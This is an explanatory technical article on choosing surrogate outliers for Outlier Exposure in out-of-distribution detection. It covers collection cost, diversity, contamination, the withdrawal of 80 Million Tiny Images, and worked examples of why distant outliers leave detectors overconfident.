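# Choosing surrogate outliers for Outlier Exposure: what they cost to collect, how far they should lie from the training data, and how they can be selected or generated

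## What is Outlier Exposure, and what are surrogate outliers?

Outlier Exposure (OE) trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on inputs that belong to none of its classes. Training uses a second set of examples from outside those classes alongside the ordinary labelled ones, and an added loss term penalises confident predictions on this second set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, hoping that a classifier trained on one set of outliers would also make low-confidence predictions on other kinds.

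In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from any other distribution, usually one whose classes the classifier does not have. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, it may be given a different skin condition, or skin with no lesion at all. A developer cannot collect every such input beforehand, so OE relies on stand-ins called surrogate outliers. The name follows *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) and, more recently, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which use the term surrogate OOD data. Other papers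 call them auxiliary outliers. Test outliers are the OOD inputs that researchers later use to evaluate the detector, and they must not be used in training.

### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A neural classifier with $k$ classes computes one number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

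The probabilities always add up to one over the $k$ known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". A classifier of cats, dogs and horses that receives a photograph of a bicycle still divides all the probability among those three classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) attributes this problem to the closed-set assumption, the common premise that test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

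This does harm mainly when the three probabilities for the bicycle come out far from equal, as they often do. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class 94%, and raising the 4 to 6 gives it 99%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit a probability of 91% on average.

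*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's top class probability approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Along almost all such lines, one logit then outgrows all the others. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but Hein and colleagues also measured the effect on real pictures. A classifier of animals and vehicles had a mean top probability of 0.949 on its own test images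 and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers.

A top probability of 0.800 for a house number is far too high, but it is still lower than 0.949, and a detector can use the difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detection score based on this idea, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector takes the largest of the $k$ probabilities and flags the input as OOD if that value falls below a threshold. The MSP is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it is useful for ranking inputs. OE is meant to widen the gap between in-distribution inputs and outliers by lowering the top probability on outliers.

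### The training objective

For a classifier with MSP as its detection score, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of the ID data, $x$ an input from it and $y$ the correct class. The classifier's output $f(x)$ is the list of $k$ softmax probabilities, and $f_y(x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct class. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}$ is the distribution of surrogate outliers, and $x'$ is one of them. $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each class $1/k$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over examples, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a uniform target is

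$$H(\mathcal{U};f(x')) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')$$

The first average is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes.

In the earlier example, the classifier of cats, dogs and horses is given a bicycle as a surrogate outlier. If it outputs 0.98 for cat and 0.01 for each of the other classes, the outlier loss is $-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.98 + 2\ln 0.01) \approx 3.08$. If it outputs one third for each class, the loss is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, the lowest value possible with three classes. A mild preference, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gives 1.17, only slightly above the minimum. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the confident prediction adds 1.54 to the objective and the uniform one adds 0.55.

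The derivative of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $f_c(x') - 1/k$. For the confident prediction, this is about +0.65 for cat and −0.32 for each of the other two classes, so a training step lowers the cat logit and raises the others. The derivatives reach zero when all three logits are equal. Wang and colleagues describe the outlier term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the uniform distribution, which measures how far the prediction is from uniform and is zero when they match. This divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by the constant $\ln k$, which has no effect on training.

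Whether the uniform distribution is the best target is still open. According to *AOE* (2026), it suppresses differences between predictions too aggressively. *AOE* instead proposes dividing the network's logits for an outlier by a temperature above 1 and using the resulting, flatter probabilities as the label.

Whatever the target, the second average covers only the surrogate outliers. The objective doesn't include the inputs the classifier will meet after deployment, so low confidence on any outliers among them has to come from generalisation.

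### Measuring a detector

Two measures recur in this literature. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

FPR95 measures performance at one strict threshold, but papers use the name for two different quantities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their threshold catches 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. Wang and colleagues, the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) and many other later papers treat ID inputs as the positive class, so their threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted as ID. *Enhancing The Reliability of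 Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used this second definition before OE was introduced.

FPR95 can be computed with either ID images or outliers as the positive class. Suppose a detector has to sort 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. At the threshold that accepts 950 of the ID images, it might also accept 300 outliers, for an FPR95 of 30%. Catching 950 of the outliers requires a stricter threshold, which might reject 120 ID images, for an FPR95 of 12%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so. Lower is better in both versions, but a figure from one cannot be compared with a figure from the other. AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score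 leaves it unchanged.

### The image sets

Most experiments on surrogate outliers draw on a small stock of public image sets:

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100: images of the same size in 100 classes, with no class in common with CIFAR-10 but some close relatives, such as pickup trucks beside trucks.
- SVHN: colour images of the digits in house numbers, also 32 × 32 pixels.
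- ImageNet: a large database of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes in its usual version and about 22,000 in a bigger one (ImageNet-22K).
- Tiny ImageNet: 200 of the ImageNet classes, at 64 × 64 pixels.
- 80 Million Tiny Images: a very large and varied set of 32 × 32 pictures from the web.

### The founding experiments

In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues trained image classifiers normally, then fine-tuned a copy of each with the OE objective, usually for ten epochs (passes over the training data). They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose it using validation outliers they had made, such as uniform noise and ID images with shuffled patches, so neither training nor tuning involved the test outliers. They also removed images from the surrogate sets that overlapped with the test sets. The table gives the results in per cent, with MSP as the score, averaged over ten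 runs and over all the test outliers for each classifier. Places365 is a set of scene photographs. FPR95 here is the rate of false alarms on ID images.

| Training data | Surrogate outliers | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
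| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The averages make OE look somewhat better than it is. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 consist of artificial noise or computer-drawn blobs, on which OE brought FPR95 below 1%. On the five sets of real images, OE lowered the average FPR95 from 40.3% to 14.9%, which is still a large improvement. OE made little difference in the hardest cases. With CIFAR-10 images as test outliers, the CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 62.1%. When the Places365 classifier was tested on scenes from 69 categories outside its own, its FPR95 rose from 87.3% to 87.5%.

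Fine-tuning barely reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's ordinary accuracy, raising its error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took more time but gave a lower error rate (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%). However, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE lost more than 10% in accuracy under covariate shift, a change in the style or quality of the images while the classes stay the same.

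How much OE helps also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues retested it in 2023 with different surrogate sets and test outliers, counting ID inputs as positive. OE cut FPR95 from 53.8% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 45.7% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it cut FPR95 only from 75.3% to 73.8%, even though the surrogate outliers came from a cleaned version of the larger ImageNet.

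### Two distances

Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the choice of surrogate outliers affects generalisation. We need to distinguish between two distances to explain how.

The distance to the training data is how much the surrogate outliers differ from the ID data in content and style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of animals outside its classes are near outliers, and random noise images are far outliers. The surrogate–test gap is how much the surrogate outliers differ from the test outliers. Papers often discuss "closeness" without specifying which of the two they mean, but surrogate outliers can be close to the training data and far from the test outliers, or the reverse.

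In the 2018 SVHN experiment, the surrogate–test gap varied while the distance between the surrogate outliers and the training data stayed the same. The surrogate outliers were varied web pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, far from the house numbers in the training data. The gap was small for test outliers from CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 pictures also occur in 80 Million Tiny Images and the experimenters had to remove them. It was wide for photographed letters, even though they look much like the training digits. OE reduced FPR95 to 0.1% in both cases, from 6.0% for the CIFAR-10 images and 6.4% for the letters.

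So OE can still work when the surrogate outliers differ widely from the test outliers, at least for a task as easy as telling digits from other things, but the gap can also make it less effective. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, OE helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most test sets with new classes but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which the paper attributes to MNIST being so different from natural images. Wang and colleagues regard the gap as the central weakness of OE, because a model trained on one kind of outlier may remain overconfident on another, giving it a class probability high enough to pass for ID.

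A developer can examine the distance between the surrogate outliers and the training data before deployment, because both sets of images are available. They can measure the gap between the surrogate and test outliers only on a benchmark, where someone has already chosen the test outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that outliers that fully represent those met in use are hard to find, so a large and diverse surrogate set has to stand in for them.

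## Why are good surrogate outliers expensive when images are plentiful?

Photographs are easy to download by the million, and Outlier Exposure doesn't need labels for them, because the outlier loss trains the classifier to make the same uniform prediction on every one. The work lies in selecting surrogate outliers that suit a particular classifier. The developer has to find pictures in the right format and from a useful subject area, remove those that show the classifier's own classes, and make sure the rest cover enough kinds of outlier. Researchers who want to publish a fair test must also remove anything that appears in their test sets. Someone also has to check that the pictures are legal and ethical to use.

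The main experiments on this question report the number of images, classes and sentences rather than hours of work or money, so any estimate of labour is rough. At one picture per second, a person would need about 22,000 hours to look through 80 million pictures, 14 hours for 50,000, and a little over four minutes for 256.

### How many outliers are enough?

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues had all of 80 Million Tiny Images available for their CIFAR classifiers, but they fine-tuned so briefly that they often used only about 1% of it, roughly 800,000 images. Detection was almost as good when they cut the set to 50,000 images, which is the size of CIFAR-10's training set and less than a thousandth of the collection. The exact source of the outliers didn't always matter much either. For a film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free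 books, raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) used far fewer surrogate outliers in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, though on a different task. They studied anomaly detection, where the detector only has to separate normal inputs from anomalous ones, not tell classes apart. Their main test uses ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes. They declare one class normal, say airliners, and train a detector on photographs of airliners together with surrogate outliers from ImageNet-22K. They first remove the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes from the outliers, so the detector never trains on the other 29 classes. At test time, it has to rank pictures from those 29 classes as more anomalous than new pictures of airliners. The researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the AUROC.

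One of their detectors was an ordinary binary classifier, which learns to output "normal" or "outlier". Another was a hypersphere classifier, which turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and treats $\exp(-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2)$ as the probability that the image is normal. Here $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$ is the squared distance of $\phi(x)$ from the origin. The loss for a single image is

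$$\begin{cases}\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is normal}\\[2pt] -\log\!\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore pulls normal images towards the origin and pushes outliers away from it. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the loss, while one at a squared distance of 3 adds only 0.05. In practice, the squared distance was replaced with a variant that is less sensitive to extreme values. The binary classifier learns only what separates the two sets it has seen, whereas the hypersphere classifier would still gather the normal images in one place without any outliers, so it depends on them less.

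The best earlier result on ImageNet-30 was an AUROC of 91.6%, from a method that used no outliers. With the full outlier set, the binary classifier reached 97.7% and the hypersphere classifier 97.3%. The binary classifier needed only about 256 randomly drawn outliers to beat the earlier result. The hypersphere classifier did better with fewer than about 32 outliers, but the two performed almost equally well when outliers were plentiful.

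Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the outlier set to a single image. They used an evolutionary search to find the best one for each normal class. They started with 64 random images and trained a detector with each as its only outlier. They then favoured the images that had worked best, replaced some of them with similar-looking ones, and repeated the process for 50 rounds. On ten of the ImageNet classes, the best images gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 79.3%, about the same as 32 random images did, and the binary classifier 75.5%. A closely related detector trained without any outliers scored 61.1% across all 30 classes.

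Even a single effective outlier can be hard to find. The search judged every candidate by its AUROC on the test set, which a developer doesn't have before deployment. According to its published settings, it also trained a network more than 6,000 times for each normal class. The result is better evidence that individual outliers differ enormously in value than that one would be enough in practice.

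The worst outliers support that reading. With the most harmful single outlier for each class, the binary classifier's average fell to 26.3%, well below chance, so it usually ranked normal images as more anomalous than real anomalies. Pictures with colour patterns like those of the normal class were more common among the worst outliers. This runs against earlier studies in which outliers near the training data had been useful, though Liznerski and colleagues suggest that the earlier finding may not hold when outliers are very scarce. A developer could hardly have guessed the best outliers for the class of ships, which were all brownish outdoor photographs for the hypersphere classifier and ranged from greenery to stylised text for the binary classifier.

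### Covering enough kinds of outlier

Fifty thousand pictures drawn at random from a collection as varied as 80 Million Tiny Images still show many different things, so the success of small samples like this doesn't mean that any 50,000 pictures would work.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a limited number of CIFAR-100 classes. They reported average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher is better. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of all outliers that the detector flags. Their tests contained one outlier for every five ID images, so flagging inputs at random would score about 17%. The table shows the class-count results alongside their main results for CIFAR-10.

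| Surrogate outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5 |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5 |

Going from 10 CIFAR-100 classes to 30 raised average precision by 6.6 points, but going from 30 to 50 raised it by only 0.2. Using the web pictures gave even higher average precision, which may mean that they contain kinds of outlier that CIFAR-100 lacks. The comparison with that last row is loose because CIFAR-100 was normally one of the test sets for this classifier.

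The class counts don't isolate diversity perfectly either. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if the experimenters used all of them, going from 10 classes to 30 also raised the number of images from 5,000 to 15,000. Another result from the same work is harder to explain by the number of images. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved over using no outliers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, as many as had been enough when drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, but its images show only ten kinds of thing. The two datasets were also just as far apart in the reverse experiment, where CIFAR-100 outliers helped a CIFAR-10 classifier a great deal. Some doubt remains because the CIFAR-100 task is harder to begin with, but lack of variety is the most natural explanation.

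Liznerski and colleagues came to the milder conclusion that diversity matters less than one might expect, and that having many examples is enough to make an ordinary classifier competitive. They took one CIFAR-10 class as normal and drew outliers from a varying number of CIFAR-100 classes. Detection improved with more classes, but a single outlier class already gave good results. For example, a network trained only to tell automobiles from beavers separated automobiles well from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, which don't include beavers.

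The two findings can both be right, because the tasks differ in how much the detector has to treat as normal. Automobiles look fairly alike, and a network can learn to tell them from almost anything else by comparing them with beavers. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to accept ten classes, from frogs to ships, and one kind of outlier covers only a small part of what lies outside them. Liznerski and colleagues found some support for this when they treated all classes but one as normal and the remaining class as the anomaly. Both of their detectors then needed more outliers to perform well. OE for classifiers resembles this harder setting, since a classifier's known classes together make up its ID data. The figure of 256 outliers is therefore a poor guide to how many a classifier with a hundred classes would need.

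Diversity is also harder to collect than quantity, because downloading more images doesn't necessarily add new kinds of outlier. The CIFAR-100 experiment was easy to run because other people had already sorted the images into classes, so the experimenters could add a new kind of outlier by picking a class. A developer with a large set of unlabelled images doesn't know how many kinds it contains, or which kinds the classifier will meet after deployment.

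### Cleaning the set

Any large image collection will include some pictures of the classifier's own classes, and using these as surrogate outliers is called contamination. If a photograph of a cat is among the surrogate outliers for CIFAR-10, the classification loss trains the classifier to predict "cat" confidently on one picture, while the outlier loss trains it to give a uniform prediction on another just like it.

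Keeping a classifier's own classes out of its surrogate outliers is easier when the image collection has reliable labels. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all 200 of their Tiny ImageNet classifier's classes from ImageNet-22K by deleting the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes. They deleted only the CIFAR pictures themselves from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was gathered automatically using nouns from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. The remaining images very probably include many other pictures of CIFAR classes, such as cats and trucks.

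A developer whose classes match no category in a labelled collection faces the same difficulty. The only thorough remedy is for someone to look at the pictures, which is feasible for a few hundred but not for 80 million. The finding about small outlier sets is useful here because, as Liznerski and colleagues point out, people can select the outliers in a controlled way if OE doesn't need a huge collection.

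Researchers also have to remove any overlap with the test sets, so they can't simply take any large collection and start training. If the same pictures were used for training and testing, the gap between surrogate and test outliers would partly disappear and the detector would look better than it is. Liznerski and colleagues followed the 2018 practice and removed the overlap.

The outliers also need a suitable format. The images in 80 Million Tiny Images are too low in resolution for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, so Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-22K for those. Text took more preparation. For their text classifiers, they filtered poor-quality sentences out of the Wikipedia articles used as outliers. For a character-level language model, they also converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed every character that never occurs in the model's training text. Without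 such steps, the network can recognise an outlier from an easy cue such as a capital letter, and so reduce the outlier loss without learning anything about content. In their text experiments, making the outliers look more like the training data improved detection significantly.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images was the most varied collection used in the first Outlier Exposure experiments. In the summer of 2020 its creators, Bill Freeman and Antonio Torralba of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University, took it offline and published a letter explaining why. Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at the privacy company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, had found offensive material in it while auditing large image collections. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures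 were labeled with a racist slur, and the collection also contained pornographic pictures taken without consent.

The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) reprints the creators' statement. They apologised and traced the derogatory categories to an automatic collection procedure that relied on WordNet nouns. They decided against repairing the dataset because it was too large to inspect by hand and its 32 × 32 pixel images were often too small for people to recognise. Both problems bear directly on the cost of outliers. Even if manual inspection were feasible, they wrote, it could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image. They permanently withdrew the dataset and asked other researchers to stop using it and anyone with a copy to delete it.

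OE doesn't use the labels of its outliers, so no OE classifier was trained on the slurs, but the classifiers were trained on the pictures, and the makers' request covers the whole collection. Complying was awkward for researchers because the published CIFAR results depended on these pictures, and a new method trained on other outliers would no longer be directly comparable. Two years after the withdrawal, Liznerski and colleagues still trained some of their models on 80 Million Tiny Images. They acknowledged the offensive content and said they needed the dataset to compare their results with earlier work.

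Other researchers changed their outliers, as Wang and colleagues did when they retested OE in 2023. Researchers were already using ImageNet-22K for larger pictures, and Liznerski and colleagues used it for photographs of objects, birds and textures.

ImageNet raises its own questions about clearance because many of its categories describe people. Its makers count 2,832 such categories in the full collection but only three in the usual 1,000 classes (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), and they warn that training classifiers of people on those categories can be problematic. ImageNet-22K is usually prepared for OE by deleting the usual 1,000 classes, which leaves more than 2,800 categories of people among the outliers. The classifier then learns to treat pictures of these people as foreign to its classes, though it doesn't learn to name them. Liznerski and colleagues warn more generally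 that the choice of outliers may bias a model towards flagging certain things as anomalous, which matters if the model is used to screen images or monitor a public place.

Test data can be withdrawn too. The experiments in *AP-OOD* largely follow an earlier study of text summarisation but leave out one of its test sets, a collection of forum discussions, because that set was retracted.

### Where web pictures fail

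Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks in which the known classes and the test outliers are both everyday photographs. Random web pictures suit these tasks, but they are much less useful when the anomalies are small differences within one kind of image.

Plentiful images can make poor surrogate outliers, as results on the manufacturing dataset MVTec-AD show. The detector trains on photographs of intact objects, such as screws, bottles and sections of carpet, and then has to pick out defective ones. The hypersphere classifier of Liznerski and colleagues scored an AUROC of about 70% with all of ImageNet-22K as surrogate outliers, and the binary classifier scored 66%. A specialised method from the same year, which started from a pretrained network, scored about 99%. Adding more ImageNet pictures made little difference. A network can tell a cat from a screw without using the screw's thread,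 so it can train on cat pictures without learning what a damaged thread looks like. Industrial pictures would be more useful, but they are not widely available, so some specialised methods make artificial defects instead.

Random pictures helped with textures, though much less than with objects. On a set of 47 texture classes, such as "cracked" and "braided", the binary classifier scored 73.3% with ImageNet outliers, against 56.8% for a detector trained without outliers. On a set of 200 bird species, where the anomalies are other birds, the scores were 84.1% and 59.0%. Both scores with outliers are far below the 97.7% on ImageNet-30, and for textures the number of outliers again had little effect. These networks were trained from scratch, and pretrained image-and-text models did much better on both sets.

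Liznerski and colleagues expect random photographs to be uninformative for medical images too, although they did not test this. Useful outliers would then cost more to collect. For a classifier of skin lesions, an informative outlier might be a photograph of some other skin condition, which requires a patient's consent and usually a specialist to identify the condition. Outliers are also harder to collect for paired sensors, such as a camera and a depth sensor that record the same scene, because an ordinary web photograph supplies only half of each pair.

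Some outliers are hard to collect because they rarely occur. *AP-OOD* gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from the sounds they make. Engineers can record healthy machines whenever the factory runs, but machines seldom develop faults, so collecting a diverse set of faulty recordings takes a long time. Translation from a language with few speakers raises a similar problem, because little other text in that language exists to serve as outliers. The paper therefore argues that a detector should work with no outliers and improve steadily as they become available.

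Its own method does this for language models. Such a model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. A common detector averages a text's embeddings and measures how far the average is from that of the training texts, but averaging can hide what is unusual. Suppose every training text has one token at $(1,1)$ and one at $(-1,-1)$, while an unfamiliar text has tokens at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both average to $(0,0)$, so the detector can't tell them apart.

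*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights. For a text $Z$ with token embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_S$ and a learned vector $w_j$, it computes

$$q_j(Z)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{S}e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_r}}\;w_j^\top z_s,\qquad d^2(Z)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(q_j(Z)-q_j(\tilde Z)\big)^2$$

where $\tilde Z$ is all the training texts joined together, $M$ is the number of learned vectors, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the direction of $w_j$. In the example, take a single vector $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$. The tokens of a training text have products of 2 and −2 with $w$, and the weighting gives 98% to the 2, so $q$ is about 1.93. Both tokens of the unfamiliar text have a product of 0, so its $q$ is 0 and its squared distance $d^2$ is about 3.7.

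The method can learn the vectors from ID texts alone. When surrogate outliers are available, it uses the same kind of loss as the hypersphere classifier, with $d^2(Z)$ in place of $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$, to make the distance small for ID texts and large for the outliers. Training does not change the language model.

The main experiment used a model that summarises BBC news articles. The surrogate outliers were general web text, and the test outliers were articles from other news publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. AUROC rose as the experimenters increased the number of surrogate outliers from 0 to 10,000, and the method beat three alternatives at every number. But the gains could only be small, because the method already averaged 98.9% over the four test sets without training on any outliers. Even that result relied on some outliers, since the experimenters used a separate portion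 of the web text to choose the method's settings.

There is less evidence for the machine sounds that motivate the argument. *AP-OOD* includes an audio test on recordings of 15 machines, in which a network learned to classify seven and the detector had to flag the other eight as unfamiliar. The detector's FPR95 was 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for the maximum softmax probability. However, it trained without outliers and had to detect different machines rather than broken ones, so it is still unclear how many recordings of real defects a developer would need.

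## Why can outliers far from the training data leave a detector overconfident?

ImageNet photographs made poor surrogate outliers for damaged screws because a network can tell a cat from a screw by outline or colour alone. Similarly, if the surrogate outliers used in Outlier Exposure look nothing like the training data, a classifier can minimise the outlier loss and still give a high class probability to unfamiliar inputs that lie closer to the training data.

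### How the training signal runs out

Take a classifier of cats, dogs and horses whose surrogate outliers are all images of random noise, and suppose that it later receives a photograph of a fox. It can end up confident about the fox in four steps:

1. The outlier loss penalises confident predictions on noise images and on nothing else, so no term in the objective depends on the prediction for the fox.
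2. Noise is easy to recognise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and in noise they don't. A network that picks up this one cue can make a uniform prediction on every noise image without learning anything more about animals.
3. The noise images then have almost no further effect on training, because the derivatives of the outlier loss are zero for a uniform prediction. A photograph of a wolf would go on having an effect for much longer, because the classification loss keeps raising the network's confidence on dogs that look like it.
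4. The fox has the smooth colours of a photograph, so the noise cue is absent, and it has fur and pointed ears. Neither loss has settled what the network should predict for such an input, so the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates. If fur and pointed ears have come to count as evidence for "dog", it will probably be a confident "dog".

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as surrogate outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) adds that outliers nearer the decision boundary are more informative about where in-distribution data end.

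### A one-dimensional example

The effect is easy to calculate when each input is a single number. Let the ID data come from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test outliers from $N(3,1)$. The surrogate outliers come from $N(m,1)$, where we choose $m$. The detector's only task is to tell ID examples from surrogate outliers, and it trains on equal numbers of each.

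The density of $N(\mu,1)$ at $x$ is proportional to $e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2}$, so the log-odds that $x$ is an ID example rather than a surrogate outlier are

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}{p(\text{surrogate}\mid x)}=\frac{(x-m)^2}{2}-\frac{x^2}{2}=m\left(\frac{m}{2}-x\right)$$

They are zero at $x = m/2$, so the best boundary lies halfway between the two means, and the detector flags everything above it. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from $N(0,1)$ falls below $z$, the detector misses a share $\Phi(m/2-3)$ of the test outliers and wrongly flags a share $1-\Phi(m/2)$ of the ID data.

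| Surrogate mean $m$ | Boundary | Test outliers missed | False alarms on ID data | ID probability for an input at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 97.7% | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% |

With $m=10$, the detector makes fewer than one error per million on the kinds of data it trained on, yet it misses nearly all the test outliers and is extremely confident that they are ID. At an input of 3, the log-odds are $10(5-3)=20$, or about 485 million to one in favour of ID. The detector is the best possible one for its training data, so these errors don't come from a poor fit. Testing it on held-out surrogate outliers would not reveal the problem, because it classifies almost all of them correctly.

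In the same example, the training signal from the outliers shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. For a two-way detector, the derivative of the loss on an outlier with respect to the log-odds equals the ID probability the detector gives that outlier. At the centre of the surrogate outliers, this probability is about 0.011 for $m=3$ and about $2\times10^{-22}$ for $m=10$.

Moving the surrogate outliers closer to the training data helps only up to a point. At $m=1$, the detector catches almost every test outlier but rejects nearly a third of the ID data. The sum of the two error rates is lowest at $m=3$, where the surrogate and test outliers come from the same distribution.

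In this example, the distance of the surrogate outliers changes the detector's confidence and default boundary, but not how it ranks inputs. The log-odds fall steadily as $x$ rises for any positive $m$, so all four detectors rank inputs in the same order. Each has an AUROC of 98.3%, and each would miss 8.8% of the test outliers if the developer replaced the default boundary with a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data. Most OE benchmarks measure ranking, so the example can't explain a drop in AUROC on real images.

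### What the detector estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, supply one by working out what an ideal detector learns from surrogate outliers. Write $p(x|i)$ for the density of the ID data at $x$, $p(x|o)$ for the density of the surrogate outliers, and $p(i)$ and $p(o)$ for their shares of the training examples. With unlimited data, a detector that minimises the usual two-way loss outputs

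$$p(i|x)=\left[1+\frac{p(o)}{p(i)}\cdot\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}\right]^{-1}$$

This ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio $p(x|i)/p(x|o)$, whatever the shares are. The detector therefore estimates how much more common an input is among the ID data than among the surrogate outliers, not whether it is common among the ID data at all. In the example with $m=10$, the ID density at 3 is only a ninetieth of its peak, so 3 is an unusual value for an ID input. But the density of the surrogate outliers there is hundreds of millions of times lower than the ID density, so the ratio is overwhelmingly in favour of ID.

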